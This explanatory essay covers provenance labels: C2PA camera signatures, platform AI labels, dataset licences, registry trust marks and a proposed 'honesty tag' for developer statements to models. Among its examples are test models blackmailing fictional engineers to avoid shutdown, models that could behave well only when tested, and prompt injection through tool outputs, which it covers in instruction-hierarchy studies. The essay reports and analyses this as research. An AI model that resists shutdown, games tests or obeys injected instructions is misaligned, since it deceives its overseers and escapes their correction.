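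On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photos. Adam Horshack found a flaw in one of the camera's shooting modes that let it sign images it had not captured, and Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signature was genuine and the hash matched, but the label gave the wrong origin for the picture.

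Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's servers. The available checking tools also didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting, so the flying pug picture still passed by default and failed only when someone turned the setting on.

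The flaw also harmed honest photographers. Nikon told them that credentials on pictures they had already taken were no longer valid proof of provenance. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. The service was still switched off almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Short certificate lifetimes, which limit the damage from a stolen website key, would not have solved this problem. A website needs a valid certificate only while someone is visiting it, but people may need to verify a news photo's origin twenty years after it was taken. C2PA therefore lets a signer add a timestamp from an independent service, which shows that the certificate was valid when the camera signed. With a timestamp, both good and bad signatures remain valid after the certificate expires. Revocation is the main defence against bad signatures already made, so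 the tools' failure to check for it matters a great deal.

The scale of signing makes this more serious. Hanna (2026) reports in *Introducing Credentio* that nearly 40 Google products have attached credentials to tens of billions of generated files. A flaw in one popular product could make the same kind of false record possible on every device that runs it, unlike the scattered mistakes of a careless human reviewer.

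A camera's credential can also be accurate but misleading. If someone photographs a screen showing a fake image, the credential correctly records that a camera took the picture. Sony offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat picture on a screen. This prevents the simplest trick but can't detect a staged scene.

### Labels that platforms leave off

A credential in a file helps people only if the website displays it. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested this by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

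Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Some failures may therefore result from what platforms choose to show rather than from the standard itself.

If half of 1,000 posts were AI-generated and no platform ever mislabelled a genuine one, then at Indicator's rate 164 AI posts would be labelled and 336 wouldn't, so 40% of the unlabelled posts would be AI-generated. At Pinterest's rate, the figure would be 31%. In either case, a label would prove that a post was AI-generated, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that it was genuine. However, the audit included no genuine photos, so it didn't measure how often platforms wrongly label real pictures as AI-generated, and a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from it.

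Meta's experience suggests that such errors occur, or at least that users see them as errors. In 2024 it began marking photos "Made with AI", and photographers objected when the label appeared after minor edits, such as extending a background. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info", which is harder to call false but tells the viewer less. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, argues that even a perfect measure of how much AI someone used would not show whether the result is deceptive, since changing one word in a video of a president can be enough to deceive.

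Indicator's figures predate the labelling rules that took effect in California and the European Union in August 2026, and the platforms may have improved since.

### What readers think a label means

*Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, 2025) tested how 202 British and American readers responded to provenance labels on news pictures. The researchers randomly assigned the readers to four groups. One group saw no labels, one saw a simplified C2PA label, and the other two saw a letter grade for the picture's provenance information, either in colour or in black and white. The grade was always an A. Over three rounds, each reader chose articles from sets of four. In the groups that saw labels, two articles in each set had one.

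All three groups that saw labels reported more trust in the articles they chose than the group without labels did. Their trust in the pictures was slightly higher too, but those differences could be due to chance. The labels therefore raised trust in the text of the articles, although they described only the pictures.

When the researchers asked what the label represented, 44% of the readers who had seen one chose "How trustworthy the article is". This figure probably understates the confusion. Readers could select several answers, and the researchers counted "How trustworthy the image is" and "How much of the picture is real/fake" as correct, though C2PA itself says a credential doesn't establish either. Only 2 to 6% of readers, depending on the label, clicked to see an explanation.

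The experiment used a mock website and roughly 50 readers per group, and the C2PA label was a static imitation. It also measured only relative trust, by asking readers whether they trusted the article most among the four on offer. Forstner and colleagues don't report whether trust rose only for the labeled articles. Still, the result suggests that organizations should be careful about how they present these labels. The British government began a trial of Content Credentials in October 2026, and Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says they will help people "spot trusted government content", although a credential can confirm only that the content came from the government.

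### What EU law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Organizations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. They must also disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but Guinard said that systems already on the market had until December to comply with the marking rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

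The law doesn't prescribe a technology. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and its first draft, from December 2025, stated that no single method was sufficient. Under the draft, companies would combine signed metadata, such as a Content Credential, with an invisible watermark, and offer the public a free way to detect their marks. The draft also proposed a common icon for deepfakes. Combining metadata with a watermark makes sense because websites often discard metadata, though watermarks can disappear too.

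An AI mark differs from most labels in this field because many holders would rather not have it. Someone who spreads a fake video tries to remove its "AI-generated" mark, whereas a seller tries to get a "verified" badge without deserving it. Rules about who must apply and display the mark therefore matter more than rules about who may issue it. The AI Act places its marking duty on the company that provides the generator, which does little to stop a person who runs an open model privately and removes the mark. It also doesn't require social networks to display the mark, the step where Indicator found so many failures. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to disclose provenance data.

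### Licence labels on training data

A dataset's licence states how people may use the dataset, for instance whether a company may use it in a commercial product. Developers usually read the licence on the website where they download the dataset, and that label may have been copied from another copy.

In a 2023 audit called *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre and colleagues, a team of legal and machine-learning experts, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with the ones shown on popular hosting sites. More than 70% of the datasets on those sites had no stated licence, and the error rate exceeded 50%. If that error rate applies only to the stated licences, fewer than 15% of the datasets had a correct one. The researchers found many of the missing licences at the original sources, which reduced the share of datasets without a known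 licence to about 30%.

The true licences were often more restrictive than the hosting sites indicated. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions. The bias may arise because a permissive label attracts more users to a dataset, or because people who repackage data drop conditions they find inconvenient, but the audit doesn't establish which. In their later position paper, Longpre and colleagues add that developers often use fine-tuning datasets in ways the licences forbid. They also point out that companies have a reason to say little about their data, since disclosure can invite a lawsuit. They suggest legal protection for those who do disclose.

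*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, a follow-up audit in 2024, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences themselves, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. Someone might collect videos from a website that forbids commercial use and release the collection under a licence that permits it. The dataset's label would match the licence its creator chose but still mislead a company about what it may do with the videos. An audit that only compared the licence on the hosting site with the one on the creator's page would count this label as correct.

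Licence labels also don't indicate whether the content is safe to use. LAION-5B was among the most widely used collections of captioned images until its hosts took it down after reports that it contained child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues note that methods for removing data from a trained model are unreliable, so a label corrected after training may come too late.

Data Leverage, a newsletter on the economics of AI data, proposed in April 2026 that contributors sign statements about their own work. A doctor might state that they wrote a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training a medical model. Others could sign linked statements about how experts evaluated the model and which model produced a given answer. Statements from the original author would avoid the copying errors that the audits found. But the proposal needs what it calls "a credible process for deciding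 who counts as a verifier", because otherwise anybody could claim to be the doctor.

### What "verified" means for tools, skills and packages

An agent's abilities depend on other people's software. It may call a tool on a server, load a skill (a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular task) or install a package of ready-made code. The main public collections of packages are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The labels used by these and similar registries confirm quite different things.

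| Mark | What the issuer checks | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Listing in the official MCP Registry | The publisher controls the account or web domain in the tool's name | Identity |
| "Verified publisher" of extensions for Microsoft's VS Code editor | The publisher controls a web domain and has had an extension listed for at least six months | Identity |
| Provenance on npm, attestations on PyPI | Which project and automated build produced the package | Origin |
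| "Verified" connector for Claude | Anthropic has reviewed the connector's quality and security | Content |
| "Featured" extension for Google's Chrome browser | Google's staff have reviewed the extension against its recommended practices | Content |

The first three rows list provenance labels, whatever their names suggest. Both npm and PyPI say this in their documentation and warn that a package with a valid mark may still be malicious. But a user who sees a tick and the word "verified" beside a publisher's name could easily assume that somebody had inspected the software.

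#### Harmful items with valid marks

An identity check fails when an attacker takes over a genuine account. In two attacks on the npm package registry in September 2025, the registry correctly identified the accounts that published the malicious packages. In the first, an attacker tricked the maintainer of 18 packages into revealing login details, then released versions that diverted cryptocurrency payments. Together, the packages had more than two billion downloads a week. Later that month, a self-spreading program infected hundreds of other packages by stealing their maintainers' credentials.

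An origin check can catch some attacks of this kind. In December 2024, attackers interfered with the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package on PyPI. The first two malicious releases carried valid attestations because they came out of the project's real build process. The attackers then used a stolen key to publish two more without attestations. A program that refused unattested releases from any project whose earlier releases had attestations would have blocked the second pair but accepted the first. The attestations later helped investigators work out where the attackers had got in.

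Reviews of content have a different weakness, because software changes after the review. In December 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a Chrome extension with some six million users and Google's "Featured" badge, had been collecting people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other AI systems. The collection began with an update in July 2025, which browsers installed automatically. Anthropic's verified connectors can change after review too. If a mark covered only the reviewed version and disappeared when the developer released a new one, users could at least see when the review had gone out of date.

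#### Why the counts don't measure the marks

In early 2026 Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the main registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, and judged 341 (12%) malicious. A single campaign accounted for 335 of these, and without it the rate would have been 0.2%. Around the same time, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry. It confirmed malicious content in 76 (2%) and reported critical security problems in 13%.

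The 12% and 2% figures differ partly because the two companies searched different collections and applied different standards. Both companies sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicize high figures. The dominance of one campaign is probably the more useful finding. As with poisoned training documents, much of the risk depends on how many items one applicant can submit. ClawHub had allowed almost anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub to publish skills. It responded by automatically scanning them for known signs of malicious software, which detects harmful programs better than harmful instructions in ordinary English.

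Neither company compared skills that had a trust label with skills that didn't, so we can't tell from their figures whether a label would have helped. Reported incidents don't measure this either, because people notice a harmful item with a badge and rarely count the harmful items without one. Suppose a registry holds 99,000 safe packages and 1,000 malicious ones, and 19,800 of the safe ones carry a mark. If ten malicious packages also carry it, journalists can report ten failures even though safe packages are 20 times as likely as malicious ones to have the mark (a likelihood ratio of 20). If 200 malicious packages carry it, the ratio is 1 and the mark doesn't help distinguish safe packages from malicious ones. A reader who hears about only ten cases can't tell which situation applies.

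Registries are well placed to check whether their marks are informative. They know which items they removed for malicious behaviour and which of those were marked at the time, and they can count the marked and unmarked items among the rest. Publishing these four counts each year would give a rough likelihood ratio with almost no extra work. The ratio would somewhat overstate the marks' value if reviewers looked less closely at marked items, so the registry would also need to inspect random samples of marked and unmarked items.

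## Tags reserved for true statements to a model

The registries' marks help an agent judge other people's software. An AI developer could also label its own statements to a model, so that the model would know which to believe. Lukas Finnveden proposed such a label in *Being honest with AIs*, an essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) then set out rules for it, including limits on overuse. Nobody has tried the label in practice, so the case for it rests only on reasoning about its design.

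### Why a model might not believe its developer

Developers often test models on invented situations because many of the situations that worry them are too dangerous to create for real. For instance, Anthropic gave fictional dilemmas to models from several developers, and some of the models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. A model that has learned about such tests has reason to doubt anything unusual its developer tells it.

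This becomes a problem when the developer is sincere. One of Finnveden's examples is an offer to pay a model for evidence that its goals differ from the ones its developer intended. The payment could be computing time or money for causes the model chooses. If the model mistook the offer for another test, it would have little reason to accept, and the developer would lose the evidence. Finnveden also wants developers to be able to pay models not to hide their abilities, and to ask models whether they consent to their work.

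Suppose a model expects 99 fake offers for every genuine one. The careful issuer's label from the earlier examples, with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise the probability that an offer is genuine from 1% to only about 8%. Raising that probability to 90% would take a ratio of about 900. If every genuine offer carried the label, no more than about one fake offer in 900 could carry it.

### The honesty string

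Finnveden proposes an "honesty string", a piece of text that a company shows a model only when everything it tells the model in that context is honest. The company would also never mislead a model about which string it had chosen. It could still test models as before in contexts without the string. Software would delete the string from customers' messages by default. Outside organizations could use it if they let the company audit their requests to check for lies.

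Only one company issues this label, and it charges no fee, so nobody can shop around for a lenient issuer or pay for approval. The label can still fail if the company overuses it or lies, or if someone else imitates it.

### Forethought's rules

Forethought, a research group, wrote its draft for an imaginary company and calls it a rough research note. The draft replaces the string with a pair of tags, and the promise covers only the text between them.

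| Rule | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Named administrators | Let only designated staff use the tag, and set them a "reasonably high bar" for doing so |
| Rare use | Use the tag only if a model might otherwise disbelieve a statement and its disbelief would cost something significant |
| Filtering | Delete the tag and close lookalikes from customers' messages and from internal tools' input |
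| Training | Teach models what the tag means and how to tell it from similar text |
| Logs | Record every authorized use and every known unauthorized one |
| Quarterly review | Have a compliance officer check the logged uses |
| Public reports | Publish the policy, and report each quarter on whether the company followed it |

The draft has two exceptions. The first is pretraining, where the tag may appear beside false statements, for example when people discuss it on the web. Removing those pages would give models a distorted picture of the policy. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models used the text around a tag to learn how far to rely on it, so later training would have to teach them to distinguish discussions of the tag from real uses.

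The second exception is for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some models must withstand any input, and the company may be unable to filter the tag out of their inputs. Testers may then put lies inside the tag, provided the company has trained that model not to treat the tag as a sign of truth. Finnveden accepts that a company cannot both test a model on every input and have that model trust its tagged statements. However, a model that had learned about this exception might be unable to tell whether it applied to itself.

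Checking is easier when the tag is rarely used. If administrators used it 30 times a year, the compliance officer could examine every use, whereas the Gujarat back-checks covered a fifth of readings. But the draft doesn't require the officer to be independent of the company, and the officer would miss a lie that nobody logged. Forethought relies partly on whistleblowers, whom the company would promise not to punish.

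The draft also sets no numerical limit on the tag's use, unlike Harvard's cap on As, so the limit depends on the administrators' judgement. It doesn't explain how the company could change the policy either, though Forethought says a real version must. Without a set procedure for changes, the company could keep the tag but weaken the standard behind it. Even strict administrators could tag a false statement by mistake, since the promise rules out only deliberate deception.

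### What a missing tag would mean

If a developer used the tag often, a model could treat a missing tag as a sign of lying. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 statements to a model about the model's situation, of which 100 are false because they belong to tests, and the developer never tags a false statement.

| Share of true statements with the tag | True statements without it | False statements without it | Chance that an untagged statement is false |
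|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

If 10% of a developer's statements to a model are false and the developer tags only 1% of the true ones, the model learns almost nothing from a missing tag. If the developer tags 99% of the true ones, an untagged statement is probably false, so tests that depend on the model believing a false statement are close to useless. For example, if the developer put a tagged "this is a real deployment" into every real task, a model could recognize tests by the missing tag and behave well only in them.

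Forethought's rule that the tag be used rarely is meant to prevent this, but it may not be enough, because a tag that is rare overall can still be common within one kind of statement. Suppose the developer makes 20 genuine offers and 80 fake ones, and tags all the genuine ones. Those 20 tags are a tiny share of what the model reads, but every untagged offer is fake. A model could also respond to any offer by asking for the tag.

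Finnveden separately proposes that developers never fake deals, which would remove the 80 fake offers in this example. Forethought's draft bans fake offers only to models that don't know about the policy or are confused about it. A wider ban would prevent experiments on how models respond to insincere offers, and Forethought hasn't settled whether those experiments are worth the loss of trust.

### Whether to publish the tag

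Finnveden would publish the tag so that later models could learn it from public discussion in their training data. Forethought leaves open whether to publish it. Publishing the tag gives models more evidence that the policy is real, but also helps anyone who bypasses the filter to lie convincingly.

The filter can't protect an open model that somebody runs on their own computer. Forethought would train such models to understand how weakly the company can enforce the policy, which is honest but leaves them without a tag they can rely on. A filter also can't stop a customer from inventing another tag and claiming that the company uses it. Finnveden would train models to be sceptical of such claims. A company would need to test whether this training worked, because an unfamiliar tag sometimes outdid the reliable one in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments.

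A footnote to *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests keeping the tag secret and publishing only its hash. Anyone who saw the tag could confirm that it matched the hash, but nobody could work out a well-chosen tag from the hash alone. But a model can't easily compute the hash without outside software, and the company could fake the software's output.

Digital signatures have the same problem. The company could sign each statement, and the model would check the signature. Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to do this unaided, in a single pass through its network. If outside software did the checking, the company would have to guarantee that nobody had tampered with the software, which Finnveden guesses is about as easy as filtering a plain string. Finnveden says someone may find a cleverer method. Even then, a signature is only a provenance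 label, so the model would still have to decide whether the company was telling the truth.

### Trusting the company that controls the training

A developer could train a model to trust the tag and then use it to lie to the model. Sutradhar and Roger's experiment showed that a model's confidence in a tag is no evidence that what it marks is true.

Finnveden and Forethought both reply that a company can leave a paper trail. If the company adopts the policy early and in public, people will discuss and criticize the policy online, and those discussions will end up in later models' training data. A capable model might conclude that nobody would have faked so much varied material. Forethought would add the company's internal messages and logs to the trail, and would forbid the company to remove evidence of violations.

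Reserving a tag for true statements might work, but nobody has tested it. Slocum and colleagues showed that a large body of consistent generated documents can mislead a model. In the future, both models' ability to spot forgeries and developers' ability to make them may improve.

Under the earlier rule about issuers, the company has reason to lie when f > pV, so raising the chance of discovery, p, or its loss if caught, V, could also help keep it honest. The company earns no fee for using the tag, but its gain, f, could still be large if one lie persuaded a dangerous model to reveal itself. Logs and whistleblowers raise p, and another footnote to the draft suggests raising V through a contract that makes the company pay for violations. Forethought notes that no law protects AI systems from fraud, so a human organization would probably have to enforce the contract.

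A good record would help too, but a company that rarely used the tag would have a short one. If outsiders confirmed that 30 tagged statements were all true, a model could be 95% sure only that the rate of false ones was below about 10%. Those 30 might also fail to predict whether the company would lie when it had the most to gain. And the model would learn of the record, the contract and any audit through text that the company could alter. Neither Finnveden nor Forethought has a complete answer to this.

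### Markers that separate messages

Chat models already use labels that only certain software may issue. A model receives its input as one stream of text, and the software around it inserts markers to show where each message begins and what role it has. The system or developer message contains instructions from whoever built the application, the user's message contains the request, and a tool's message contains what the tool returned. These markers are provenance labels, and developers also train models to rank the roles, so that the system message should override the user, and the user should override instructions inside a tool's output.

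Models differ greatly in how reliably they follow the higher-priority source when instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 such conflicts. On average, they followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's request over a tool's output 69.6%. GPT-5.4 scored at least 97% on both. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction from a tool, while the open model Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5%.

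*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used training to raise GPT-5-Mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of whether it followed the ranking.

High scores don't show that a model responds to the marker itself, which only software may insert, because a system message usually also comes first and reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these cues in 14 open models. They kept the policy, its position and its written label ("Operator policy for this deployment") the same, but put it in either a real system or developer message or a user message. In tasks about which tool to call or where to save a file, the policy prevailed less often in the system or developer message than in the user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with reasoning on or off.

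Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its marker. They cite studies from 2025 in which moving an instruction to a different role often left the output unchanged. Laddha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kumar and Chopra in which seven of eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers to trivia questions when a "verified source" note supported wrong ones. A developer that introduced an honesty tag would therefore have to teach models both to trust the tag and to distrust ordinary claims of authority.

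*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested tags written into the prompt, which is closer to Forethought's proposal. Each tag gave an instruction one of up to 12 priority levels, and the model had to follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflicted. The best models passed fewer than half of the 853 tasks. One mistake failed a whole task, though, and a single honesty tag would be much simpler to follow. But changing only the format of the tags lowered the performance of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, so a company would have to choose the tag's form carefully and test it.

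The software that adds role markers doesn't always use them strictly either. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, put some of their own text into messages marked as the user's. In training data that included such messages, the marker would be less reliable evidence of who wrote the text.

Except for Kumar and Chopra's, these experiments test which instruction a model follows or whom it identifies as the speaker. They don't test which statement it treats as true, so they are only indirect evidence about an honesty tag. The best scores suggest that a well-trained model could learn to respect such a tag, but the weaker results make it unsafe to assume that a model will do so just because outsiders can't insert the tag.

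### Whether any company has adopted a policy

No AI company appears to have adopted an honesty policy of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, comes closest. Anthropic weighs honesty towards Claude against the need to test it in artificial scenarios, and hopes to help Claude "trust us when it counts", but the document includes no tag and no rule about when staff may deceive the model. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the models it deploys, with narrow exceptions. Forethought's draft would require this too, so that a company could later compensate a model it had deceived.

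Finnveden describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt, without using a tag, offered Claude a deal to reveal misalignment and kept the main commitments. However, the original prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude. A tag around the offer alone could have been accurate, but Claude would still have weighed the offer using false information about its training. For similar experiments, Finnveden suggests telling the model that other things it has read may be untrue, but that the company will honour these particular commitments.
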